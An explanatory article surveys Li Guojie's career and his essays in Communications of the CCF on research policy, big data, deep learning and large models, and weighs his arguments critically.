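# Li Guojie's Essays on Computing and Artificial Intelligence in Communications of the CCF

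## Li Guojie and the magazine he wrote for

Li Guojie (李国杰, born 1943) is a Chinese computer scientist. He led the development of the Dawning supercomputers, directed the Institute of Computing Technology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and was president of the China Computer Federation (CCF), the professional society of Chinese computer scientists. For two decades he has written short essays on where computing is going, many in the federation's Chinese-language magazine, *Communications of the CCF* (CCCF). The early essays deal mostly with research policy and China's dependence on foreign technology. He turned to big data in 2012, later to deep learning and the large models behind ChatGPT, and in 2026 to the boundaries of AI.

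### From a transistor factory to Dawning

Li graduated from Peking University in 1968, during the Cultural Revolution, and spent the next ten years on a military farm, in a transistor factory in Guizhou, and then in a computer factory in Shaoyang, his home town. He entered graduate school at about 35. According to the Greater Bay Area Science Forum's *Li Guojie* (2022), he finished his doctorate at Purdue University in 1985, worked in a laboratory at the University of Illinois, and returned to China in 1987 to join the Institute of Computing Technology. His fields were computer architecture, artificial intelligence and parallel algorithms, which split one computation among many processors.

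In 1990 Li became director of the National Intelligent Computer Research and Development Center. In *造就战略科学家梯队，培养科技战略意识*, an essay on what makes a "strategic scientist", Li (2022) recalls an official of the state science commission telling him at the time that China had plenty of scholars who wrote articles but most lacked people like Deng Jiaxian. Li took as his model Deng, a physicist who had led the design of China's nuclear weapons and, like Li, had studied at Purdue.

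In 1995 Li founded the company now called Sugon to make and sell the Dawning machines (曙光, Shuguang). *Honorary College Master Guojie Li* (2023), a profile by the Shenzhen University of Advanced Technology (SUAT), names him as chairman of its board and says it went public in 2014. He also ran the Institute of Computing Technology from the end of 1999 until 2011. Hou's *做中国信息产业和高技术领域的“领头雁”* (2003), written from the institute's own office, reports that researchers there produced Loongson 1, the first high-performance general-purpose processor to which China held the rights, and a Dawning computer that ran at more than three trillion operations a second.

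CCF (2026) cited this work on computers and processors, along with Li's "strategic thinking", when it gave him its Life Achievement Award for 2025. Li was more modest in the 2022 essay, writing that he had made no major technical invention in the more than thirty years since his return, and that he took comfort in the twenty or thirty younger colleagues who had become leading figures in the field. So his authority when he writes about AI comes from choosing large projects and seeing them through, rather than from inventing the methods he discusses.

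### The magazine

CCCF grew out of a reform in 2004, the year Li became president, when the CCF became a society of individual members. In *横看成岭侧成峰*, Shi Yuanchun (2018) looks back on five years as the magazine's editor for special topics and remembers Li insisting that a learned society had to live up to the name and produce scholarly products. The magazine, one of those products, first appeared in March 2005 for the whole membership, and Li made himself editor-in-chief. He still held that post in August 2018, years after he had stepped down as president and become honorary president.

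The readers were computer scientists of every kind, which made the articles hard to write. A database specialist had to be able to follow an article on chip design, and a chip designer still had to learn something from it. Li told contributors that they must understand a problem thoroughly before they could explain it in plain words. The editors nearly banned formula derivations from the special topics and tried to keep contributors from submitting literature reviews. Li repeatedly recommended *Scientific American* as a model because its scientists could tell a story without jargon.

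Before each issue came out, Li read the articles and sent the editors his verdict on each one. Shi describes waiting for that monthly email with hope and some dread, because Li criticized everything from an article's idea to its punctuation and figure labels, whoever the author was. Shi was writing about a former chief for an anniversary issue, so his account may be somewhat warm, but the magazine printed photographs of the early handwritten reviews beside it. From May 2015 Li also opened every issue with a comment, and by August 2018 he had written forty in a row. Much of his profession read the magazine, and he had no editor above him who could reject a piece.

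In May 2025, the CCF split CCCF into a new journal for academic articles, *Computing Magazine of the CCF* (计算), and a newsletter for the society's news and views (CCF, 2025). Members receive both. CCF describes the journal as a joint publication with Harbin Engineering University. The university's *First Editorial Board of HEU-Sponsored Journal Computing Established* (2026) gives the university a larger role, as the journal's sponsor, with a ministry supervising and the CCF giving guidance. The new editors are Liu Yunhao and Yu Zhiwen, with a board of 54. Li's essays of 2025 and 2026 appear in the journal, where he is now a contributor and not an editor.

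### What kind of essay

The Institute of Computing Technology's *科普*, a list of Li's popular writings, gives the title of his founding editorial for CCCF as "Promoting independent innovation in computer science and technology". "Independent innovation" (自主创新) is a Chinese policy term for developing and owning technology at home rather than licensing or copying it from abroad. According to Shi's summary of the editorial, Li wanted in-depth, readable articles that would uncover the "deep causes" behind the direction of the field and stir the imagination. He also wanted the magazine to become a bugle call for independent innovation.

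Good prose and technological independence are related aims if, as Li seems to believe, researchers who only follow foreign papers never learn why a field advances and so never lead it. In the 2022 essay he supports this with a story from a 1991 visit to the United States, where he met a well-known Chinese-American scientist who attacked the 863 programme, the state's fund for high technology. The scientist said that China should make keyboards, mice and monitors and leave high-performance computers alone. Li concluded that a country which let such people write its plans would crawl along behind others forever. One conversation is weak evidence for a rule about who should advise a government, though the later record of the Dawning machines does count against this scientist's advice.

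His essay of January 2012, "Earnestly strengthening forward-looking research" (切实加强前瞻性研究), began as a keynote at the federation's national conference in Shenzhen two months earlier. According to the federation's summary of the issue, CCF's *《中国计算机学会通讯》2012年第1期出版* (2012), Li argued that China's computer industry was stuck because it lacked breakthroughs in key technologies, and that research institutions should join forces to do "big things". The same issue carried a translation of a blog post by the American computer scientist James Landay, whose title said that China would overtake the United States in computing "maybe, someday".

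In slides from December 2011, *对高端人才引进的几点看法*, Li (2011) placed Chinese computing at the front of the second rank, ahead of other developing countries but not yet among the leaders. He noted that the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American computing society, had more than five hundred fellows at the time, about twenty of them ethnic Chinese and none working in mainland China. Election to an American society is a rough measure because it depends partly on personal connections, but those alone do not easily explain a count of zero.

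Li's remedy of joining forces is easier to dispute than his diagnosis, because it makes many groups depend on one choice of direction, and Li himself has described how such choices go wrong. In 2022 he complained that big projects still failed to bring the strongest teams together, because scholars came to planning meetings to share out the flats when the task was to build the house. He also warned that choosing the wrong leader can ruin many talented people, and that celebrity scientists who are good at publicity can draw officials into fields that only look ready for a breakthrough. He wanted research institutions to tolerate whistleblowers to guard against this, but the essay doesn't really explain how a system that pools its resources on a few "big things" would leave them much room.

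The 2022 essay is also a good example of how Li argues. It is a two-page piece in *Science and Technology Review* (科技导报), another magazine for a broad scientific readership. Li wrote that many people in China wanted the state to pay any price for the most advanced lithography machine, the device that prints circuits onto silicon, because they believed that building one would be enough to end foreign governments' hold over the country's chip supply. He disagreed, citing a survey by the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Making chips at the 14-nanometre level, which he put five generations behind the leaders, takes 164 kinds of processing and measuring equipment. China had yet to develop about three quarters of them, and for nearly half it either could not say how long development would take or did not yet have the ability to do it. Li admitted that the academy's resulting advice was not eye-catching.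 It recommended putting more weight, for the next few years, on older processes of 55 to 28 nanometres, which serve more of the market.

He had made a similar argument in 2018, after the United States cut off the telecoms manufacturer ZTE from American suppliers. Li (2018) accepted that curiosity-driven research matters, but wanted more work that starts from a definite problem and goal. China was spending over $260 billion a year on imported chips. He wrote that it could not replace them all and did not need to. Instead, it should sort them by urgency and work on those whose loss could bring an industry to a halt.

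Li likes to make forecasts as well as write about policy. In *Information Science and Technology Outlook*, which covers the first half of the century, Li (2010) predicted that step-by-step improvement of existing information technology would run into insurmountable obstacles within twenty years, by about 2030, and that a revolution in information science might follow.

### What Li has at stake

Li founded a company that sells computing power and has advised the state on what to buy and fund, so he is not a neutral observer of the policies he writes about. He drafted the report that proposed the state's special project for core electronic devices, high-end chips and basic software. The Institute of Computing Technology's *发展战略*, a list of his strategy papers, includes recommendations for the 863 programme and an essay titled "High-performance computers are an advanced productive force". The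 institute's *最新学术报告及文章* lists a July 2012 proposal that the 973 programme, the state's fund for basic research, take up big data. His CCCF essay on the scientific value of big data came out two months later.

These ties don't make Li wrong, and it would have been hard to find anyone in Chinese computing at the time with comparable experience and no such ties. They are, however, a reason to read some of his claims with care. When he wrote in 2022 that Dawning computers and Hygon and Loongson processors had become the mainstream products of a self-reliant Chinese industry, he was judging work he had contributed to, and the Dawning computers were his own company's. In July 2026 the business newspaper 21世纪经济报道, in *李国杰院士拆解AI赛道三大核心命题* (2026), reported that he had named two main tasks of the moment: trustworthy AI and an all-Chinese supply of computing power, from which Sugon stands to gain.

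Some of his other positions conflict with that interest, or at least don't serve it. A maker of supercomputers wants the most advanced chips it can get, and would not obviously profit from his advice to concentrate on older ones. In the same remarks of July 2026, Li doubted that the Transformer, the network design behind today's large models, could produce true general intelligence by itself, a view that would be unlikely to help sell machines for running Transformers.

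### Symbolic AI, neural networks and large models

Li's essays on AI assume that the reader knows two ways of making a machine behave intelligently. In **symbolic AI**, the older of the two, people write down what they know as facts and rules, and a program draws conclusions from them. A medical program might hold the rule that a patient with a fever and a stiff neck may have meningitis. Given both symptoms, it reports possible meningitis and can show which rule it applied. Many such programs search for a solution by trying one step after another until they reach a goal. With 10 options at each step and 20 steps to go, there are 10<sup>20</sup> paths, so designers need shortcuts or very fast computers. When Li took over the intelligent computer centre in 1990, an "intelligent computer" largely meant a machine for this kind of work, and Japan had spent the 1980s on a state project to build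 hardware for logical inference. Symbolic AI does badly at tasks whose rules nobody can state, such as recognising a friend's face.

A **neural network** gets by without written rules. It consists of many simple units, each of which takes in some numbers x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results with a constant b, and passes the sum through a simple function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

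A common choice of f turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output y then goes to other units. What the network can do depends on its weights and constants, together called its parameters, which a training procedure finds. The procedure gives the network an example, such as a photograph of a cat, and measures how far the output is from the right answer. It then calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would have reduced the error, and adjusts them all a little in the better direction. After millions of repetitions, the network may recognise cats in photographs that weren't used in training. What it has learned is stored across many numbers, none of which can be read on its own as a rule about cats.

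**Deep learning** is the same method with many layers of units, each working on the output of the one before. In a network for images, the first layers typically respond to edges and patches of colour, later ones to textures and shapes, and the last to whole objects. These stages form during training, without anyone programming them.

A **large model** (大模型, the usual Chinese term) is a deep network with billions of parameters, trained on a very large amount of data. The best known ones work on text. During training, the model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters to give the actual next piece a higher probability. To write, the model picks a likely piece, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. Developers turn such a model into an assistant like ChatGPT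 by training it further on examples and ratings of good answers.

Training involves simple arithmetic, but a great deal of it. A common rule of thumb is about six operations per parameter for each piece of text. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion pieces, a modest size by 2026 standards, therefore needs roughly 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. The Dawning computer that Li's institute was proud of in 2003 would have taken more than six thousand years to perform them.

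## Big data and deep learning: the essays before ChatGPT

Deep learning needs a lot of data and arithmetic, and Li wrote about the data first. In March 2012 the Obama administration announced a $200 million research programme on "big data". Li (2012) responded in the September issue of CCCF with *大数据研究的科学价值* ("The scientific value of big data research"). He thought everyone had noticed the economic value of data but that its scientific value was underrated. He wanted to start an argument among scientists, and much of the essay consists of questions he leaves open.

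### Profit as the driving force

Some sciences produce enormous amounts of data. Microscope images of one cubic millimetre of brain, detailed enough to trace the connections between neurons, take up more than a petabyte (10<sup>15</sup> bytes). But Li wrote that most of the recent growth in data came from everyday life. He cited an estimate by the market researcher IDC that the world created or copied 1.8 zettabytes (1.8 × 10<sup>21</sup> bytes) in 2011, about nine thousand times his figure for everything ever printed. Individuals accounted for 75% of it, mostly as pictures, video and music.

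The companies holding this data had the strongest reason to analyse it. IBM had spent $16 billion on thirty acquisitions related to big data since 2005, and eBay could calculate how much money each keyword in its advertisements brought in. Li concluded that business profit was the main force behind big data research. He also thought this explained why the methods had spread so fast in commerce. A company that finds a measure strongly correlated with profit can adopt it without asking why it works.

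eBay is an awkward example for that last point. When economists working with the company later switched off its search advertisements in part of the United States, sales hardly changed, because most of the people who clicked would have bought anyway. So businesses need to know about causes too, at least when they are deciding what to pay for.

Li saw that engineering was also ahead of science in the American government's programme. Only the National Science Foundation spoke of forming a distinct discipline, and most of the other projects dealt with the efficiency of algorithms and systems. Moving data had become the largest cost in information systems, and the cheapest way to send a very large data set was to put the disks on a plane or a truck. Because of this, he wanted designers to bring the computation to the data. He advised computer scientists to work as "assistants" to biologists,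 astronomers and others for at least five to ten years, because the scientific questions were still in those fields.

### What would a science of data study?

Li doubted that data should be treated as a natural object with laws of its own, as some researchers wanted. He thought a regularity in astronomical data was probably a law about stars, which astronomers would still have to test by observing the sky. He asked whether a science of data would have anything left to find if the laws of physics, biology, society and so on were set aside.

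His condition was that relations found in one field's data must carry over to other fields. His one encouraging example came from IBM, where algorithms for analysing power grids also worked for water supply and traffic. This is weaker evidence than he needed, since the algorithms may work for all three only because grids, pipes and roads are physically alike.

He found a better precedent in databases. People once doubted that databases could have a general theory. Then, after years of practice with other designs, Edgar Codd found what the uses of databases had in common and built the relational model, which stores data in linked tables. Li expected a science of data to emerge the same way, after enough unsolved technical problems accumulated.

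His main candidate for a common structure was the network. Genetic data form networks of genes, and web data reflect networks of people. Researchers can use the same measures for both, such as the average number of steps between two nodes. In an ordinary "small world" network of N nodes, that number grows like ln N. In a random scale-free network, where a few nodes have very many links, it grows only like ln ln N. For a billion nodes, ln N is about 21 and ln ln N is about 3. Such results hold whatever the nodes represent, and Li suggested that the scientific problems of big data might essentially be problems of network science. Deep learning models, by contrast, learn from text and images without anyone first mapping the network behind them.

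### How much data is enough?

Computer scientists usually measure how hard a problem is by the time and memory needed to solve it. Li proposed adding the amount of data as a third measure, which he provisionally called "data-volume complexity" (数据量复杂性).

When someone estimates how often a fair coin lands heads from n tosses, the typical error is 1/(2√n), or 0.05 after 100 tosses and 0.005 after 10,000. More data always helps a little, and Li thought that problems of this kind probably had little scientific value. He suspected that other problems could not be solved with any amount of data. He was most interested in problems that become solvable only once the amount of data reaches a threshold, beyond which more data adds little. He wanted a theory that could predict, before anyone processed the data, how good a solution a given amount would allow.

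Li asked a good question in 2012 but looked for the answer in the wrong place. The prediction error of large models follows a scaling law, falling predictably as parameters, data and computation grow. Developers can therefore estimate a model's error before training it, which is close to what Li wanted. But the improvement is gradual, as with the coin. Li (2024) still kept the idea of a threshold, suggesting in *智能时代呼唤新的科研方法* ("The intelligent era calls for new research methods") that neural networks might be near the level of complexity at which they can handle hard problems.

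He was also too pessimistic about running time. In traditional machine learning, algorithms whose running time grows like N log N, or even N³, for N items of data could be acceptable. He wrote that for petabytes, even linear time would be hard to accept. Training a large model takes roughly linear time, and companies have paid to do it anyway.

The essay does not mention deep learning. In October 2012, a month after the essay came out, a deep network from the University of Toronto won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin. It had trained on 1.2 million labelled pictures, or about 1,200 for each kind of object. Li had pointed out that a child of two or three can learn to recognise an animal or a car from a few dozen. He thought that research into how children do this would be of lasting use, and that the next task was to turn big data into small data rather than to collect more.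 The Toronto result showed that much could be done without solving that problem, but it did not explain how children learn from so few examples.

### Correlation and the fourth paradigm

In his last talk, in 2007, the American computer scientist Jim Gray described a "fourth paradigm" of science, after experiment, theory and computer simulation. A simulation calculates the consequences of equations that people have written. In the fourth paradigm, researchers start from the data and use statistical algorithms to search for patterns, if necessary without any hypothesis. Li's examples of success were Google's ad placement and IBM's question-answering system Watson, which are impressive products but not scientific discoveries.

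Chris Anderson, the editor of *Wired* magazine, had gone much further in 2008, declaring that correlation was enough and that the flood of data made the scientific method obsolete. Li repeated a line that Anderson's article credited to Peter Norvig, Google's research director: "All models are wrong, and increasingly you can succeed without them." Norvig has denied saying it. Li called Anderson's position extreme and noted that most scientists did not share it.

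To show what correlation leaves out, he used an example from the statistician Chen Xiru. Smokers get lung cancer several times as often as other people, but if a gene made people both enjoy smoking and develop lung cancer, the figures would look the same even though smoking was harmless. Similarly, swallows often fly low before it rains, and people might wrongly conclude that the swallows cause the rain.

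Li's inference that statistics, strictly speaking, cannot test causal relations is too strong. A correlation alone can't establish a cause, but researchers can work out what should happen under each causal explanation and use statistics to choose between them. For example, if a gene explained the link between smoking and lung cancer, quitting would not reduce the risk, because the smoker would still have the gene, but the risk does fall after people quit.

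Li also saw limits to causal explanation. Newton's inverse-square law follows from Kepler's laws by deduction, so its exponent is exactly 2, not a 1.999 or 2.001 averaged from masses of data. Such deduction works for simple, closed systems. In an open system with many interacting parts, an effect in one place may be a cause in another. Li thought causation there might really be a kind of entangled correlation, but he refused to draw a quick conclusion.

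Instead, Li asked how many problems can be solved without a hypothesis, and whether the successes came from the amount of data or from something special about the problems. He also asked what role people should play when machines learn automatically. He wrote that some fields could perhaps begin with the fourth paradigm and move back to the third as they came to understand their subject.

His comparison of physics with social science supports this cautious view. The Large Hadron Collider produces at most one Higgs particle in a trillion events, yet physicists could find it because they had designed the experiment and knew what they were looking for. Social network posts don't come from a designed experiment. They are cheap to collect but noisy and repetitive, and Li expected making predictions from them to be harder.

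### From an essay to a state programme

Later in 2012, Li and his colleague Cheng Xueqi reworked the essay for the *Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences*. *大数据研究* (Li and Cheng, 2012) adds a definition of big data as data sets that traditional hardware and software cannot handle within a tolerable time. It describes such data by four Vs: volume, variety, velocity and value. The value is great in total but thinly spread through the data.

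Li and Cheng's larger addition was the political argument that states would compete over data as they did over land, sea, air and space, and that falling behind would leave gaps in national security. They asked for a national research programme with its own funds, an alliance through which companies, scientists and government could share data, and a national open-source community. They wanted to give priority to web data, partly because of its bearing on social stability.

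These proposals fit poorly with the modest claims of the September essay. Li and Cheng still expected computer scientists to spend five to ten years helping other fields before the common questions of data science became clear, yet they wanted the state to fund its basic theory at once. It's hard to see how officials were to judge proposals in a field whose goals, by the applicants' own account, were not yet definite, though the funding could be defended as paying for the search for those questions.

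### A new stage, not a new age

By 2018 attention had moved from big data to AI. In July 2017 China's State Council, the central government, had issued a development plan for "new generation artificial intelligence" with goals up to 2030, according to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). Li took up the phrase in a lecture at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, on 29 November 2018. In the abstract, printed in the university's announcement, *理性地认识人工智能* (2018) ("Understanding AI in a Reasonable Way"), he said that the revival of AI had brought the information age into a new stage but had not begun a separate "intelligence age". He also called AI the "lead goose" (领头雁) of the digital economy.

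The abstract discusses the point about ages together with the relation between AI and computer science, and seems to base the first on the second. If AI consists of algorithms running on computers, then its revival is part of the history of computing, as is the spread of the internet. The goose fits this view because the lead goose is still part of the flock.

It would follow that a government should give AI priority without treating it as a substitute for the rest of information technology. Chips, software, networks and the digitising of ordinary firms would also need funding, since AI depends on them and produces its economic value through them. This advice is sensible, though it also suited Li's interests as chairman of Sugon.

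### Computing intelligence

Two years later Li was the corresponding author of a joint paper that made the link between AI and computation explicit. *数据科学与计算智能* ("Data science and computing intelligence"; Cheng, Mei, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) drew on discussions at a conference, so its arguments are not Li's alone. The six authors called all existing AI "computing intelligence" (计算智能), whether it follows written rules or learns from data, because computation produces it. They argued that any of these systems is equivalent to a Turing machine, the simple abstract computer that Alan Turing described in 1936.

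We can infer little about the limits of AI from the name, because a Turing machine can carry out any algorithm, given enough time and memory. Being equivalent to a Turing machine would limit AI compared with people only if human thinking does something that no algorithm can, and Cheng and colleagues did not show that. They left open whether future systems modelled on brains, evolution or societies would also be equivalent to Turing machines.

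Cheng and colleagues were firmer about the limits of the fourth paradigm than Li had been in 2012. An analysis of 1.6 million medical records had linked Parkinson's disease to the appendix. Other researchers then compared the genes, surroundings and habits of more patients, looking for a common factor, but the results were disappointing. Cheng and colleagues concluded that the fourth paradigm cannot by itself identify laws among a large number of correlations. They tentatively proposed a fifth paradigm, in which people and machines would reason together, and thought its features might become clear in ten or twenty years. Li later used the name "fifth paradigm" for what he calls AI for Research.

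The paper ends its survey with seven open questions:

1. How closely can correlation approximate causation, and when can researchers infer one from the other?
2. How much data, and how complex a model, does a given problem need?
3. How can a system with limited time and memory cope with unlimited data, as a self-driving car must on unfamiliar roads?
4. Is there a new form of intelligence suited to highly uncertain, complex systems, perhaps one that combines people and machines?
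5. What repeatable test of general AI could replace the Turing test, in which a person questions a hidden machine?
6. Can one set of measures describe the quality and complexity of data from every field?
7. How can people share data without losing control of it or exposing private information?

The first two come almost directly from Li's 2012 essay. The second also contains the paper's riskiest claim, that data science cannot keep improving performance just by adding data or parameters. Cheng and colleagues thought the "dividend" of big data was fading and that, without a theory, data-driven AI would struggle to make a qualitative leap.

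In the same year the American company OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor. It could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its instructions. ChatGPT followed in November 2022 and depended on human ratings as well as scale. The paper had listed the step from specialised to general systems among the basic unsolved problems, and developers made a lot of progress on it with larger models and very little of the theory that the authors thought necessary.

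### From stage to age

Li changed his wording after that. The title of his 2024 essay on research methods already includes the term "intelligent era". After two Nobel Prizes went to scientists for work related to AI later that year, Li (2024) wrote in *2024年诺贝尔物理学奖和化学奖为何偏爱人工智能* that AI had developed beyond expectations and that the winners had helped humanity enter this new era. He also stopped regarding AI as merely a branch of computer science. Still, Li (2025) wrote in *智能计算技术的历史性突破与巨大挑战* that mainstream AI was, from one angle, "intelligent computing technology". He had kept his view of what AI is made of but dropped the conclusion he had apparently drawn from it.

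He was right to separate the two. Whether AI opens a new age depends on how much it changes things, not on what it is built from. Computers are made of electrical parts, but few people would call the information age a stage of the electrical age.

The advice about the other technologies has held up better. In *人工智能驱动信息技术体系重构与再造*, Hong Xuehai (2025) compared fifteen years of developments in information technology with earlier Chinese forecasts. Hong found that major innovation in the field as a whole had slowed while AI advanced quickly, and expected AI to drive a rebuilding of computing, data and networks over the next ten years. Hong works at Li's old institute, so this opinion is not fully independent. It supports the idea that AI leads the other technologies and needs them to be rebuilt around it. But if AI speeds up while the others slow down, its rise is hard to describe as one more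 stage in their common progress.

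## Large models: a new way of computing, and its limits

To explain why large models work so well, Li (2024) wrote in *Big data and computing models* that the success of AI came from a change in the model of computation and was not essentially a "miracle" of large computing power. He made the same claim in two other essays that year. Li had founded a supercomputer company, so he had little to gain from this claim, but it was welcome in China, which could not buy the best chips.

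### Does learning go beyond the Turing machine?

A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite list of rules. For each state and each symbol under the head, a rule specifies what to write, which way to move and which state comes next. To add one to a binary number, for example, the head starts at the rightmost digit. As long as it finds a 1, it writes 0 and moves left. When it finds a 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and stops. Simple steps like these are enough to carry out any algorithm.

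Li's fullest argument that machine learning differs from Turing computation is in his January 2025 essay, *Historic Breakthroughs and Great Challenges in Intelligent Computing Technology*. A Turing machine has all its input before it starts and its rules never change, so its problem-solving ability stays constant. In machine learning, both the input and the function that turns it into output keep changing, and the system gets better. Li accepted that a digital computer performs each step as a Turing computation, but he thought that the learning process as a whole was no longer one, and that intelligence might be more than computation.

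However, a series of Turing computations is itself a Turing computation. Suppose the tape holds the training text, the starting parameters and a list of random numbers. Fixed rules then update the parameters, which are also symbols on the tape, and the same tape always leads to the same trained model. The training program stays the same throughout, as a word processor does while the document grows. Li's argument is stronger when a system learns from its users, because nobody has that input in advance. Even then, a Turing machine could compute each response from the input so far. Li (2024) had himself noted in *Intelligent Scientific Research (AI4R)* that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's 1943 neural model can compute the same things as Turing's.

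So the thesis has to be about efficiency. Li wrote in the same essay that understanding language and recognising patterns are NP-hard for the Turing model, yet large models handle them well. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. But NP-hardness concerns exact solutions in the worst case, and large models give good answers in most of the cases people bring to them. They also run on ordinary computers, which a Turing machine can imitate with a fairly modest slowdown, so they are fast because their task is easier and not because they are a faster kind of machine.

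Li explained this better in October 2025, in *人工智能到底是一门什么学问？* ("What kind of discipline is AI?"). He wrote that a sorting program treats every list the same way, whereas an AI system can exploit special features of a particular case, such as a symmetry or a local pattern. It guesses a solution, checks it, and uses the result to direct the next guess. He connected this with the nondeterministic Turing machine, an imaginary device that always guesses right if a right guess exists. A neural network is a real device that guesses right fairly often. This seems to be the sound part of the thesis, and it is compatible with Turing's theory.

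### Computing power or method?

The AI4R essay also contains evidence against the thesis. Li wrote in it that today's neural networks have not changed substantially since McCulloch and Pitts, and that their breakthroughs came mainly from data and computing power growing by several orders of magnitude. If the model of computation dates from 1943, a change of model can't be the main reason for the breakthroughs after 2012.

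A year later Li quoted the opposite view with apparent approval. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), argued in "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) that researchers kept building human knowledge into their systems and getting stuck. He said that the breakthroughs came from search and learning, and that in the long run only making use of computation mattered. Li added that the "miracle" appeared only when models reached hundreds of billions of parameters.

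Li's example of Go helps to reconcile the two. Enlarging the board from 19 × 19 to 20 × 20 adds 39 points, each of which can be empty, black or white. The number of arrangements grows by a factor of 3<sup>39</sup>, or about 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, and no affordable computer can make up for that by brute force. Go programs succeed because a network picks out the promising moves and they search only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. Li concluded that the real miracle is the compression of the search space. Sutton could agree, since his lesson favours general methods that keep improving as computation grows.

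Once developers have such a method, though, computing power matters a great deal. GPT-3 is a good test because Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, kept nearly the same design as its predecessor. They trained eight versions, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion pieces of text each. In one test, the models had to supply the missing last word of a passage. The largest version got 86% right after seeing a few worked examples, while the best earlier system had managed 68%. The examples helped the largest version but made the smallest one worse. Both had the same design, so the difference came from scale. Li's thesis explains why networks beat hand-written rules, but not why GPT-3 beat smaller networks.

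### Models as compressed data

In January 2025, Li Guojie reported several views of what a large model is and gave most attention to that of the computer scientist Li Ming, who regards large models as compressed information. Li Ming is an authority on Kolmogorov complexity, which measures a piece of data by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A one-line program can print a million repetitions of "01", so their complexity is low, whereas a million random digits have high complexity because there is no shorter way to produce them than to list them.

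A model that predicts text better is also a better text compressor. If a model gives probability p to the piece of text that actually comes next, a good coding scheme can store that piece in about −log<sub>2</sub> p bits. A piece with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. The total for the whole text is, apart from a constant factor, the quantity that training reduces.

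Li supported the idea by arguing that training shrinks the data more than a thousandfold, from petabytes to terabytes or even gigabytes of parameters. GPT-3 doesn't fit this ratio. Its 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. Brown and colleagues began with 45 terabytes of compressed web text, about 129 times as much, but they discarded nearly 99% of it before training. The 570 gigabytes they kept are only 1.6 times the size of the model. That figure may also refer to compressed text, because it works out at 1.4 bytes per token, and a token of English averages about four characters. If so, the uncompressed text would be roughly five times the size of the model.

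Other models do reach a thousand. Meta's smallest Llama 3 model of 2024 has 8 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion pieces of text, and its ratio is nearly four thousand. The ratio depends on how long a developer chooses to train a model of a given size, so we learn little from it about what large models are. Large models also can't reproduce most of the text they trained on, whereas decompressing an ordinary file recovers all of its contents. The link between prediction and compression supports Li Ming's view much better than the ratio does.

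Following Andrew Ng, a former chief scientist of Baidu, Li also wanted developers to move from "big data" to "good data". He noted that fifty well-designed examples can be enough for a system that inspects products for defects. Filtering is the usual way to get good data from the web. However, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with a sample of 670 million pieces of web text, models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better when trained on the unfiltered text than on any of five filtered versions. The sample was small enough for the models to go through it many times, and filtering left them even less to learn from. Li's advice may therefore be weakest when text is scarce, which is the situation he was preparing for when he cited forecasts that high-quality text would run out by 2026.

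He was unsure what would replace it. In 2024 he expected synthetic data, which AI systems generate, to become the main source. By January 2025 he was warning that such data might lead to something like mad cow disease, which spread when farmers fed cattle the remains of other cattle.

### Combinatorial explosion and AI for Research

Li thinks the new methods matter most for problems with too many possibilities to try one by one. Suppose ten sample points are enough to describe a quantity that depends on one variable. With 100 variables, equally dense sampling takes 10<sup>100</sup> points, far more than there are atoms in the visible universe. Computer scientists call this growth in the number of possibilities **combinatorial explosion**. Li gave proteins as another example, putting the number of possible shapes of a protein with 100 amino acids at 9<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>95</sup>.

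Li explains that neural networks cope with combinatorial explosion by fitting a function that relies on local relations, shared patterns and a small number of hidden features, rather than by sampling the whole space. In the simplest case, the quantity might be a sum of 100 separate effects, one for each variable, and ten measurements per variable, a thousand in all, would be enough. This works only if the problem has such a structure. Proteins have it, since similar sequences tend to fold in similar ways, and evolution has left many related ones to compare. A good cipher is designed to have none, so a network trained on its output should learn nothing useful. The methods therefore get around combinatorial explosion in many problems that scientists care about, but it remains in problems without this kind of structure.

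Li called the kind of science that uses these methods **AI for Research (AI4R)** and counted it as the fifth paradigm. AI takes part in the whole research process, including engineering, and researchers combine patterns learned from data with known principles. Li gave three main examples:

- **Protein structures.** AlphaFold 2, from Google's laboratory DeepMind, predicted the shapes of 214 million proteins.
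- **Simulated molecules.** A Chinese-American team trained networks to stand in for slow quantum calculations. This made it possible to simulate 100 million atoms, and later 17 billion, at close to the accuracy of the full equations.
- **Chip design.** In 2022 his own institute's software designed a simple processor of four million logic gates in five hours.

The processor is the most interesting case for his thesis because its designers did not use a neural network. A processor has to be right more than 99.99999999999% of the time, which Li said no neural method could guarantee. The team instead used a special kind of decision diagram to cut an almost infinite search space to about a million possibilities. This supports Li's view that a good search method can matter more than a large model.

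He also asked scientists to tolerate "black boxes" (models that work although nobody can fully explain how) and hallucinations (false statements that models produce with confidence). He thought that correct guesses and hallucinations come from the same process, so preventing hallucinations would also prevent correct guesses. That may be true, but a separate check can still reject false guesses wherever checking is easier than guessing. Checking is harder in medicine, where, as Li wrote in October 2025, a new drug still needs laborious laboratory and clinical tests.

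### No longer just a branch of computer science

The October 2025 essay contains Li's clearest change of mind. He wrote that his earlier articles had stressed that AI was a branch of computer science, but that its recent progress had changed his view. Computer scientists traditionally start with an exactly defined problem, write a procedure to solve it and can check whether the answer is correct. AI researchers often can't define the problem exactly, as with recognizing cats in pictures, and sometimes there is no single right answer. For example, one English translation of a classical Chinese novel can be better than another, but no one can prove that either is correct.

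The contrast is real but too sharp, because computer scientists have long used approximate and randomised methods, and Li's own account of guessing and checking relies on a central idea in theoretical computer science. His better reason is that AI now borrows heavily from statistics, neuroscience and linguistics, and that people use it to make discoveries in almost every science.

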